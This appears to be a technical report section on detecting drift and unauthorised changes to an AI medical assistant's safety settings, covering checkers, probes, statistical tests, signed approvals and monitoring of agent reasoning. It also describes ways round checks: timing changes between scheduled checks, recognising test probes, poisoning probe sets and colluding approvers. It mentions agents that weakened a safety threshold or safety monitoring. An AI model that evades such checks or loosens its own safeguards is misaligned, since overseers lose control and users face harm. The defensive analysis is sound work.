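A checking program is of little use if one mistake or stolen password can disable both the program and the protection it checks. For example, if one administrator account can edit the threshold, the baseline and the checker's list of settings, an attacker with that account could raise the threshold to 0.90 and delete it from the list. Every later run would still report success.

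The checker needs its own credentials, which should let it read settings but not change them. An attacker who steals them can learn how the service is configured but can't use them to loosen its settings. Kim and Spafford likewise designed Tripwire to report changes rather than make them, and to run without special privileges.

The baseline should also be stored separately from the system it describes. Kim and Spafford advised keeping Tripwire's database on media that the monitored machine couldn't write to, because an intruder who could edit the fingerprints could make altered files pass the check. They also made the program self-contained, so that an intruder couldn't fool it by replacing a standard comparison tool. Tripwire's database could be public because it contained nothing that helped an attacker. An AI service's baseline is more sensitive, since an attacker could use its list of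 thresholds and exemptions to find the surface with the weakest filter. The operator should therefore restrict who can read it as well as who can change it.

The checker's alerts also need a route outside the company's main messaging system, because an outage there could block them and an administrator who can edit the system's rules could redirect them. A direct call to the on-call engineer's phone through another supplier avoids both problems.

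Even an independent checker can stop working, and staff could mistake its silence for a clean result. Staff can prevent this by having the checker send a signal, called a heartbeat, after every run. A separate, very simple program alerts them if the signal doesn't arrive. If checks run every five minutes, the program could raise the alarm after ten minutes without a signal. The payment card standard also requires staff to detect failures of change-detection mechanisms, according to WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly*.

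The heartbeat must show that the checker read the servers and compared their settings with the baseline. A checker whose credentials have expired may start on time, read no servers and find no differences. The heartbeat should therefore include the number of servers read, such as "40 of 40", and the baseline version. The company can also give a harmless test setting a deliberately wrong value, which the checker must report on every run. If that report is missing, the comparison has failed even though the checker is still running.

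The checker won't be able to check some settings, perhaps because a supplier shows them only in a web console that software can't read. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to document whatever their tools can't monitor and create a manual process for it. For the medical assistant, an employee could compare the console with the baseline each morning and sign a record.

### How long drift goes unnoticed

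The time between checks limits how quickly they can find drift. If checks run every T minutes and a change is equally likely to happen at any moment, the wait until the next check averages T/2 minutes and can be as long as T. The exposure window lasts until someone restores the protection. If the check takes C minutes to run and staff take R minutes to respond, the average window is T/2 + C + R.

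In the medical assistant, raising the threshold to 0.85 lets through 150 extra harmful requests a day, or 6.25 an hour. The table shows how many get through before a check begins.

| Time between checks | Average wait | Extra misses, average | Extra misses, maximum expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 75 | 150 |
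| 7 days | 3.5 days | 525 | 1,050 |
| 35 days | 17.5 days | 2,625 | 5,250 |

Moving from daily to hourly checks prevents 72 misses on average, while moving from hourly to five-minute checks prevents only about three more. Once checks are hourly, response time often matters more than check frequency. If staff need an hour to restore the threshold, another six harmful requests get through. Cutting that response to 15 minutes would prevent about five misses, more than switching to five-minute checks would.

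The average wait of T/2 doesn't apply to someone who knows the schedule. An insider could loosen the filter just after one hourly check and restore it before the next, and no check would find the change. An hourly check also has only a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute change made at a random time. Running each check at a random moment within its hour removes the insider's safe period and raises the average wait only from 30 minutes to 35. Request records are a better defence because they preserve the threshold used during those ten minutes for later review.

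Frequent checks also have drawbacks. Red Hat warns that very short intervals can slow both the monitored machines and the monitoring server, while long ones can miss changes or combine many into one report. Reading 30 settings on 40 servers every five minutes means 345,600 comparisons a day, which takes little computing power. But if one comparison in 100,000 gives a false difference, perhaps because a server is restarting, staff will get three or four false alarms a day, compared with about two a week from hourly checks. Rereading a setting 30 seconds after it appears to differ would prevent many of these false alarms and add almost nothing to the exposure window.

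### Check intervals in existing standards

Industry standards allow much longer intervals. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires software that compares critical files at least once a week and alerts staff to unauthorised changes, additions and deletions. WithPCI's *A change-detection mechanism (for example, file integrity monitoring tools) is deployed* reproduces the rule from version 4.0.1.

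NERC, which writes the North American power grid's reliability standards, requires operators to check the most important control systems, and some of the equipment that supports them, for configuration changes at least every 35 days. The next version of its standard on configuration changes, *CIP-010-5*, keeps this limit but changes what operators must look for. The US energy regulator FERC approved it in March 2026, and it takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

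Under the new version, operators monitor for unauthorised changes that alter how a security control behaves, including changes to logging, alerts, authentication and protection against malicious code. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that NERC wanted to move beyond "a baseline-only configuration" because virtual machines (computers simulated in software) no longer stay on particular servers. The new wording resembles the test for safety-critical settings, since both depend on whether a change affects a protection. Each operator must still define which changes count, and a poor definition could leave some important changes unmonitored.

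Operators can depart from the 35-day rule if their equipment can't support it. FERC objected that operators could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone. It approved the standard but ordered NERC to write criteria for the exception, require operators to report their use of it, and publish combined figures in an annual report to FERC. An AI company could do the same for settings its checker can't read, by requiring a written reason, another form of protection, and a regular count of such cases.

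Neither interval is a sensible target for the medical assistant. Both are minimum requirements written for card data and power equipment, and operators may check more often. A loosened filter starts letting through more harmful requests immediately, so with only a weekly check, the company would miss an average of 525 extra harmful requests before it found the change.

The company can instead calculate the checking interval from the harm it will accept. If it wants a loosened threshold to cause no more than two extra misses on average, the threshold can stay loosened for about 19 minutes. If staff or software can restore it in ten minutes and the check takes a few seconds, the change can go undetected for nine minutes on average, so the company can check every 18 minutes. If restoration takes 20 minutes, even continuous checking can't meet the limit, and the company has to speed up the response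 or reject the bad value before it loads.

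## Detecting drift by testing behaviour

Reading the settings is enough to detect drift only if the operator can see all of them and they fully determine what the service does. A company that uses a supplier's model through an API can't see most of the supplier's settings, and a service's behaviour can change while every visible setting still matches the baseline. In either case, the operator has to send test requests to the live service and check the responses.

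*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the company serves the same model that it evaluated for safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases, so an unchanged name does not show that the model is unchanged. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. By contrast, the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so customers can confirm that they are still using the deployment they tested.

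Matching settings can also mislead when a filter depends on the model. Some filters score a request using the model's internal activity instead of the text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such filters to flag 1% of harmless requests, then updated the underlying models without changing the filters or thresholds. In 18 tests covering 16 updates, the share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the medical assistant's volume, that would increase wrongful blocks from about 10,000 to about 151,000 a day. The filters still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so testing only their ranking would have found little wrong.

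### A set of probes

A behavioural probe is a test request with a known correct outcome. The medical assistant's set could include these:

| Probe | Correct outcome | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a lethal dose | Blocked | The classifier is off or bypassed |
| Harmful message that scores 0.74 | Blocked | Someone has raised the threshold above 0.74 |
| Harmless message that scores 0.55 | Answered | The threshold is below the permitted 0.60 |
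| Message from someone who has taken too many tablets | Answer refers the user to the emergency services | The system prompt has lost its sentence about emergencies |
| Request to change a prescription | Declined, with no tool call | Someone has added a tool |

The two messages that score near the threshold are the most sensitive to changes in it. A message that scores 0.99 would be blocked at a threshold of 0.70 or 0.85, so it can't reveal a move from one to the other. The company can find such messages by scoring a large collection with the approved classifier and keeping those that score just outside the permitted range.

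Each block should also leave a log entry and, where the baseline requires one, an alert. The program that sends a probe can record its time and text, and a separate program can check for the log entry and any required alert five minutes later. On Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, one flag turned off both the blocking and the logging of findings, but another fault might turn off only the logging, which probes that checked only the answers would miss.

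Shire and Kim's results support using both harmless and harmful probes. On their first group of updates, they estimated each filter's new false-positive rate by rescoring stored harmless requests. This check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on ranking ability, and cleared 90% of the rest. But when the researchers played an attacker who controlled the update, they could weaken detection of one category of harm without triggering either check. Labelled harmful requests from all three categories in the test exposed the attack. The medical assistant therefore needs harmful probes for every category it filters, since a set about lethal doses wouldn't show that the self-harm filter had failed.

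The probe set needs protection. An operator might use stored harmless requests to choose a new threshold after an update. In Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who replaced 1% of such a collection with well-chosen harmful requests could raise the new threshold so much that the filter flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates:

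| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers | Fix deployed 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
| Misconfiguration | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Wrong choices of the next word or word fragment | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

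The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

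The misrouting affected some users more than others because the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. Anthropic was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock when it published its account.

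The misconfiguration, on servers that use Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The compiler fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precisions and gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic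 confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, and later switched to an exact method.

Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and staged deployment, in which a small "canary" group gets each change first. It says the evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a benchmark score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, but on a benchmark of 500 questions with a true score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.8 points.

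Staged deployment probably failed largely because of the same weakness, since a canary group helps only if the tests can detect that its answers are worse. The change on 29 August also looked like ordinary traffic management. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the change. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

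Anthropic might have found the routing error sooner if each request's log entry had named the group of servers that handled it, because a program could then have counted the short requests reaching long-context servers. The compiler fault is harder to detect, because it could occur with every setting at its approved value. The company responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, adding a test for unexpected characters before deployment, and promising to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

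### How many probes it takes

A fault that affects a small share of requests will usually miss a small set of probes. If the share is p and the probes are independent, the chance that at least one of n probes meets the fault is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the operator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of requests affected | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 18 |
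| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 from 5 August) | 373 |
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Google Cloud) | about 749,000 |

A probe reveals a fault only if it encounters the fault and the answer is visibly wrong. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and one in ten of those answers were visibly bad, only 0.08% of probes would reveal the fault, and the operator would need about 3,700 probes. Checks with a clear right answer, such as whether the service blocked a message, therefore need far fewer probes than judgements about quality.

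Probes are not independent under sticky routing. If each account always returns to the same server, an operator who sends all 373 probes from one account has a 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server, instead of 95%. Spreading the probes over 20 accounts raises the chance only to 15%. Each probe needs a new session, and also a new account or network address if routing depends on either.

Other faults weaken a protection slightly for everyone. Suppose the medical assistant's classifier and model together stop 99% of the harmful probes, and a change cuts this to 97%. The number of harmful answers triples, but a short test would hardly show it. To compare the two rates, the operator needs this many probes before the change and the same number after it:

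n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.97. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is about 765.

| Block rate falls from 99% to | Probes needed before and after |
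|---|---|
| 98% | about 2,300 each |
| 97% | about 765 each |
| 95% | about 280 each |
| 90% | about 100 each |

If months of earlier probes have already established the 99% precisely, about 290 new ones are enough to detect a fall to 97%.

These numbers apply to outcomes that vary by chance, such as a model's refusals. A pinned classifier should give the same message practically the same score every time. If a message that has always scored 0.74 gets through on the website, engineers should investigate after one failure.

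### Keeping a running total

An operator that repeats a 5% test every day will get a false alarm about every 20 days. Waiting for 765 probes also delays the discovery of a serious failure. Sequential tests avoid both problems by updating the evidence after each probe. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends them for deployed models and describes the main trade-off between rare false alarms and quick detection.

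CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954. The operator chooses a normal rate and a bad rate, here 1% and 3% of harmful probes getting through. Each result adds to a running total the logarithm of how many times likelier that result is under the bad rate than under the normal rate. A probe that gets through adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and a blocked probe adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of blocked probes can't offset a new fault.

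The score is easier to follow in whole numbers, where each miss adds 54 points and each block subtracts one. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which monitors hosted models for falling accuracy, sets the alarm level at ln(100), or 226 points on this scale. A score starting at zero would reach that level with five misses within 49 probes.

Suppose the medical assistant sends ten harmful probes an hour. At the normal miss rate, the total tends to fall, and it reaches 226 by chance about once every 16,000 probes, or about every two months. If the miss rate rises to 3%, the alarm comes after about 310 probes on average, or 31 hours. If half the probes start getting through, it comes in about an hour. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

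CUSUM depends on knowing the normal rate. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic versions assume a known or simple distribution before the change, which is impractical for free text. Recording only "blocked" or "answered" makes the problem easier, but the normal rate still depends on the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which studies a different kind of drift, within long conversations, reports that a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other models detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other. The medical assistant's company should therefore measure the normal rate again whenever it approves a new model.

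The company should also choose the source of that rate carefully. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends collecting production data over a representative period, including busy and quiet times, then applying control charts or change-point detection. The company should compare the measured rate with the test result in the approved baseline to avoid treating an existing fault as normal.

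### Comparing two versions

An overall block rate can stay the same while individual outcomes change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for this, as part of a framework for judging deployed AI systems. It is the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, the operator estimates D on a fixed set of test requests. Suppose the medical assistant's company runs 1,000 of them through the old and new versions:

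| | New version answers | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version answers | 480 | 20 |
| Old version blocks | 20 | 480 |

Both versions block 500 requests, so the block rate is the same. But 40 outcomes have changed, so D is 4%. Staff should first read the 20 requests that the old version blocked and the new one answers. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero isn't a failure in itself, because an update may correct earlier mistakes.

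They acknowledge that the statistic can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if the new version quotes a dosage limit ten times too high, both versions have "answered" and D doesn't change. They recommend scoring the answers for correctness as well.

A model that chooses words at random may produce some different outcomes in two runs of the same version, so the company should run the old version twice to measure D when nothing has changed. Only one in 1,000 of the medical assistant's requests is harmful, so the test set needs many more harmful requests than a random sample would contain, and the company should calculate D separately for harmful and harmless requests. *RADE* is a conceptual proposal without experiments, so nobody has yet shown how well the statistic finds real faults.

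### Changes behind hosted APIs

In work published in 2022, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found significant shifts in the behaviour of a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested. They later found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed substantially over several months. Their methods needed large numbers of test questions, but newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the top candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on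 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with public weights. The researchers had contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation, which is still compatible with a change on each endpoint every two or three years. The method also works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of reachable endpoints did.

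Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, just as a small change to a filter can alter its decision on a message that scores just above the threshold. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them: the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

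In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 800 short requests per check and accumulated evidence across checks. In controlled tests, they detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next hourly check. They needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, their system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a failure.

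Other studies look for providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. In a trial with known models, the same check wrongly failed 3% of honest endpoints, so false positives alone are very unlikely to explain the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Harmful answers became more common on some endpoints and less common on others. These figures come from unofficial resellers, so they are weak evidence about the large cloud providers.

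Partial substitution is harder to detect. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) scores replies by how surprising they would be if the advertised model had written them. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

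Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. Five such questions and 250 requests were usually enough to detect when one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another, and cost less than five cents in the cases they priced. Changed settings could also trigger the test when the model was the same, which makes fraud harder to prove but helps an operator looking for drift.

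For the medical assistant, all these methods work best as a cheap first warning. They can detect that something has changed, but not whether a protection has weakened. They can also miss the loss of a protection, because a supplier could switch off a separate blocking classifier without affecting the model's reply to "x". The company could run the one-token test every hour and the full probe set after any alarm, while sending a smaller set of harmful probes continuously.

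### Probes that go stale or get recognised

Probes become less useful as language and the classifier change. When new slang lowers the classifier's catch rate, it may still block 99% of last year's probes. A new classifier version can also raise a message's score from 0.74 to 0.90, after which the message no longer tests the threshold. The company should rescore its probes at each update and replace those whose scores have moved. Leshin and colleagues note that an operator may also need to find new border inputs after each change.

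A supplier might also tune its system to a known set of tests. Abraham and Bucknall warn of this and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private, though they don't expect either measure to eliminate the problem. The medical assistant's company could keep a fixed core of probes, so that results remain comparable from month to month, and regularly add new ones. If the system still passes 99% of the core probes but only 95% of the new ones, about 280 of each would usually be enough to detect the gap. The company should first run the new probes on the approved configuration, in case they are harder.

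A dishonest provider can also treat tests differently from ordinary requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers could detect benchmark questions or randomly mix answers from two models. Miao and colleagues consider a reseller that inspects prompts and sends only suspected tests to the advertised model. A lone "x" every hour would be easy to recognise as a test. Chauvin and colleagues, who used that prompt in their log-probability study, argue that evading tests this way could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation if discovered.

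The same problem can arise by accident. If a company's engineers send probes from a test account flagged "internal", the probes may take a different route from customers' requests and skip the filter, or pass through a filter that customers don't get. Probes should come from ordinary accounts at irregular times, with wording based on real requests and no label that the gateway can read. Before testing, the operator should check its supplier's terms, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have broader terms that could cover it.

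Counting blocked messages in ordinary traffic can reveal drift even if the system treats probes differently from users' messages. At a threshold of 0.70, the medical assistant blocks about 2,950 messages a day, or 123 an hour. At 0.85, it would block about 1,300 a day, or 54 an hour. If the hourly count halves while every probe still passes, either users have started sending different messages or the system is no longer treating probes and users' messages the same way. Staff can find out which by removing personal details from some recently blocked messages and resending them from a new account.

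## Recognising unauthorised changes and raising alerts

Reading settings and sending probes can show that the medical assistant's threshold has moved from 0.70 to 0.85, but not whether anyone had permission to move it. To find out, the company has to match each change to an approval. A change is unauthorised unless someone other than its author approved the same setting, value and surface, and the change took effect within the approved time window.

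Suppose the head of clinical safety approves a threshold of 0.85 for the toxicology services, and an engineer applies it to the public website by mistake:

| | Approval | Observed change | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Classifier threshold | Classifier threshold | Yes |
| Value | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Surface | Toxicology services | Website | No |
| Time | Tuesday, 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. | Tuesday, 3:10 p.m. | Yes |
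| People | Approved by the head of clinical safety | Made by an on-call engineer | Yes |

A program that compared only the setting and the value would accept this change, and the website would miss 30 more harmful requests a day.

An approval can also cover a type of change in advance. Johnson and colleagues allow organisations to preapprove routine changes, such as a supplier's security patches, but still expect staff to test and document them. Similarly, the threshold's permitted range approves changes within it in advance, but the log should still record each change and the standing approval that covers it.

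Johnson and colleagues use "unauthorized change" for any difference between the actual configuration and the approved baseline. Any such difference needs investigation, but the term doesn't fit one caused by an expired exception, because nobody has changed anything.

The matching program needs a complete list of changes. On AWS, the CloudTrail service records configuration changes and who made them, and AWS recommends sending these records to the alerting system. The program should also check that each new value on a server has a matching change record. If it doesn't, either the record is missing or someone avoided the normal route, and staff should treat the change as unauthorised until they know which.

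Operators can make matching easier by limiting the ways to change a setting. In June 2026, FedRAMP, the US government programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, introduced a rule that providers should, where reasonable, make changes by redeploying version-controlled resources instead of editing live ones (*Change Management*, 2026). If the medical assistant's company did this, every legitimate change would come from its release system, and a direct edit to a server would be suspicious in itself.

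### Enforcing approval and keeping proof of it

Two controls in SP 800-53 cover most of the work of handling unauthorised changes. CM-5 restricts who can make changes, and SI-7 detects changes that get past those restrictions. An operator needs both because people can bypass restrictions, as an xAI employee did in May 2025 by getting around the company's required review of prompt changes.

CM-5, a control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires an organisation to define, document, approve and enforce limits on access for making changes. One example it gives is a change window, which lets staff make changes only at specified times. An enhancement to CM-5, called dual authorisation or two-person control, requires two people to approve and implement a change. Both need enough expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what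 the organisation approved.

Government approval doesn't guarantee that a supplier uses two-person control. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* lists CM-5 in the baselines for Classes B, C and D, but dual authorisation in none of them.

SI-7 requires organisations to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and to take specified actions when the tools find one. NIST points out that both errors and attacks can cause such changes. The tools it lists, such as cryptographic hashes, can show that a file has changed, but the organisation still has to check whether the change was approved. An enhancement listed in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* makes these detections part of the organisation's incident response, so that someone follows up on them.

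Digital signatures let servers enforce two-person approval themselves. The author of a change records the setting, the old and new values, the surface, the time window and a unique number, and both the author and the approver sign the record. Before loading the new value, a server checks that both signatures are valid, that they belong to different people, and that the record describes this server's surface. The unique number prevents anyone from reusing the approval. The record includes the old value because, if someone else has changed the setting since the review, the approver was looking at a different change. CM-14, the SP 800-53 control for signed components, covers software and firmware, so an AI operator has to extend it to prompts and thresholds.

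The company also needs a log that reveals tampering, such as a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 212 of 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 213. An attacker with full control of the log could hide the edit by recalculating the 288 entries that follow, which would take less than a second. The company can prevent this by sending the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to a separate system every minute. The count also reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the end.

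Separation of duties keeps one person from controlling both the changes and the records of them. NIST advises that staff who administer access should not also administer audits, in guidance reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. Otherwise, an administrator being audited could block the audit or modify its records, as myctrl.tools' *AU-9 (04) Protection of Audit Information* explains. In the medical assistant's company, the platform team could manage the servers while the security team managed the log.

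### Dishonest approvers and software agents

A match proves that someone approved a change, but the approver may be the wrongdoer. If the head of clinical safety wanted to weaken the filter, the rule against approving one's own changes would prevent them from acting alone. They could still work with an accomplice or persuade a junior colleague to propose the change. The change would then meet every condition for authorisation, however harmful it was.

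NIST suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. If the release system chooses an approver at random from six people, an insider with one accomplice among them has a one-in-six chance of drawing that accomplice. But if the insider can withdraw and resubmit the request to get a new draw, four attempts raise the chance to 52%. The system should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a change. Behavioural probes provide a further check, because a harmful message that gets through is evidence of a fault no matter who approved the setting.

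A software agent may use the credentials (passwords or access keys) of the person it works for. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to reduce complaints about the medical assistant, and the agent uses the engineer's account to raise the threshold to 0.85. The log will show that the engineer made the change, and investigators may question the wrong party. The agent should have its own account, and each record should name both the agent and the person who gave it the task.

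With separate accounts, however, the engineer could approve the agent's change, and the software would record two different names even though one person had both requested and approved it. The matching rule should therefore treat an agent and the person directing it as a single author. An agent could also approve a change if it had access to an approver's account, so approval should require something software can't do alone, such as touching a physical security key. These rules matter even if nobody intends harm, since the agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring did so during routine work.

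### Emergency changes

Two-person approval can take too long when a fault is already harming users. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public safety depends on an immediate response, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Johnson and colleagues recommend reviewing unscheduled changes faster, and retroactively analysing, testing and approving changes that staff made outside the normal process.

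For the medical assistant, an emergency exception could work as follows:

1. The on-call engineer selects the setting and surface, enters a reason, and chooses a value within limits set in advance, such as a threshold of up to 0.85.
2. The release system applies the change immediately, with an expiry time four hours later, and notifies a second person.
3. The approved value returns automatically when the four hours end, unless the second person has agreed to an extension.
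4. Someone other than the engineer reviews the change the next working day.

If the engineer uses this exception for the website, it will miss about five extra harmful requests in four hours. Each server should store the expiry time itself, so it can return to 0.70 even if the release system is down.

If the reviewer approves the change retroactively, the approval should be a new log entry that leaves the original record and alert intact. If a late approval could erase an alert, an insider could make a change first and look for a willing approver afterwards. The company should also count its emergency changes. If one change in five is an emergency, staff are probably using the emergency procedure to avoid a slow review.

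### The false-alarm problem

Unauthorised changes are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company makes 2,000 changes of all kinds a day, of which 2 are unauthorised, and a detector catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,998. It raises about 22 alerts a day, of which only about 9% are real.

The company can do much better by restricting alerts to safety-critical settings. Suppose those settings account for 40 of the daily changes, including both unauthorised ones:

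| Changes examined | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| The 40 safety-critical ones | 2 | 0.4 | 84% |

If each alert takes 15 minutes to investigate, the daily work falls from five and a half hours to about 36 minutes. Staff are also more likely to take an alert seriously when most alerts are real.

These figures depend on how common unauthorised changes are. If there were 2 a month instead of 2 a day, the restricted detector would still raise about 12 false alarms a month, but only 14% of its alerts would be real. The same detector applied to all changes would raise about 600 false alarms a month, and one alert in 300 would be real.

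The restricted detector would also miss an unauthorised change to any safety-critical setting left off the list, such as a routing rule. The company can reduce this risk by putting the 20 or so flagged changes to other settings in a daily report for someone to read in working hours.

The company can also lower the 1% rate by keeping better records, because many false alarms come from poor ones. An approval for 2 p.m. may use local time while the server's log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* requires log times to be in UTC or to state their offset from it. A rollout may also run a few minutes past its window. One approved change to 40 servers produces 40 log entries, so a mistake in the approval could trigger 40 alerts unless the software groups them by approval number.

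### Review first, quarantine at a higher level

Some signs of an unauthorised change are ambiguous, and shutting down a service over each one would do more harm than good. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule for AI agents at financial institutions, under which weak evidence goes to a person and only strong evidence triggers a shutdown.

Their monitor examines the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the riskiest agents, the average of at least 500 vectors from validation tests serves as the baseline, g. The monitor compares it with p, the average of the agent's most recent vectors (100 in the simulation):

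D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The threshold for D, called δ, allows a chosen rate of false alarms, which is 5% for the riskiest agents. The response depends on how far D exceeds δ:

| Value of D | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to δ | None |
| Above δ, up to 1.5δ | A person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while it keeps running |
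| Above 1.5δ, or a review still open at its deadline | Quarantine the agent and block every agent that depends on it |

Reviews are due within two days for the riskiest agents, five for the middle tier and 14 for the lowest. A quarantined agent has to pass its full validation tests before it can return.

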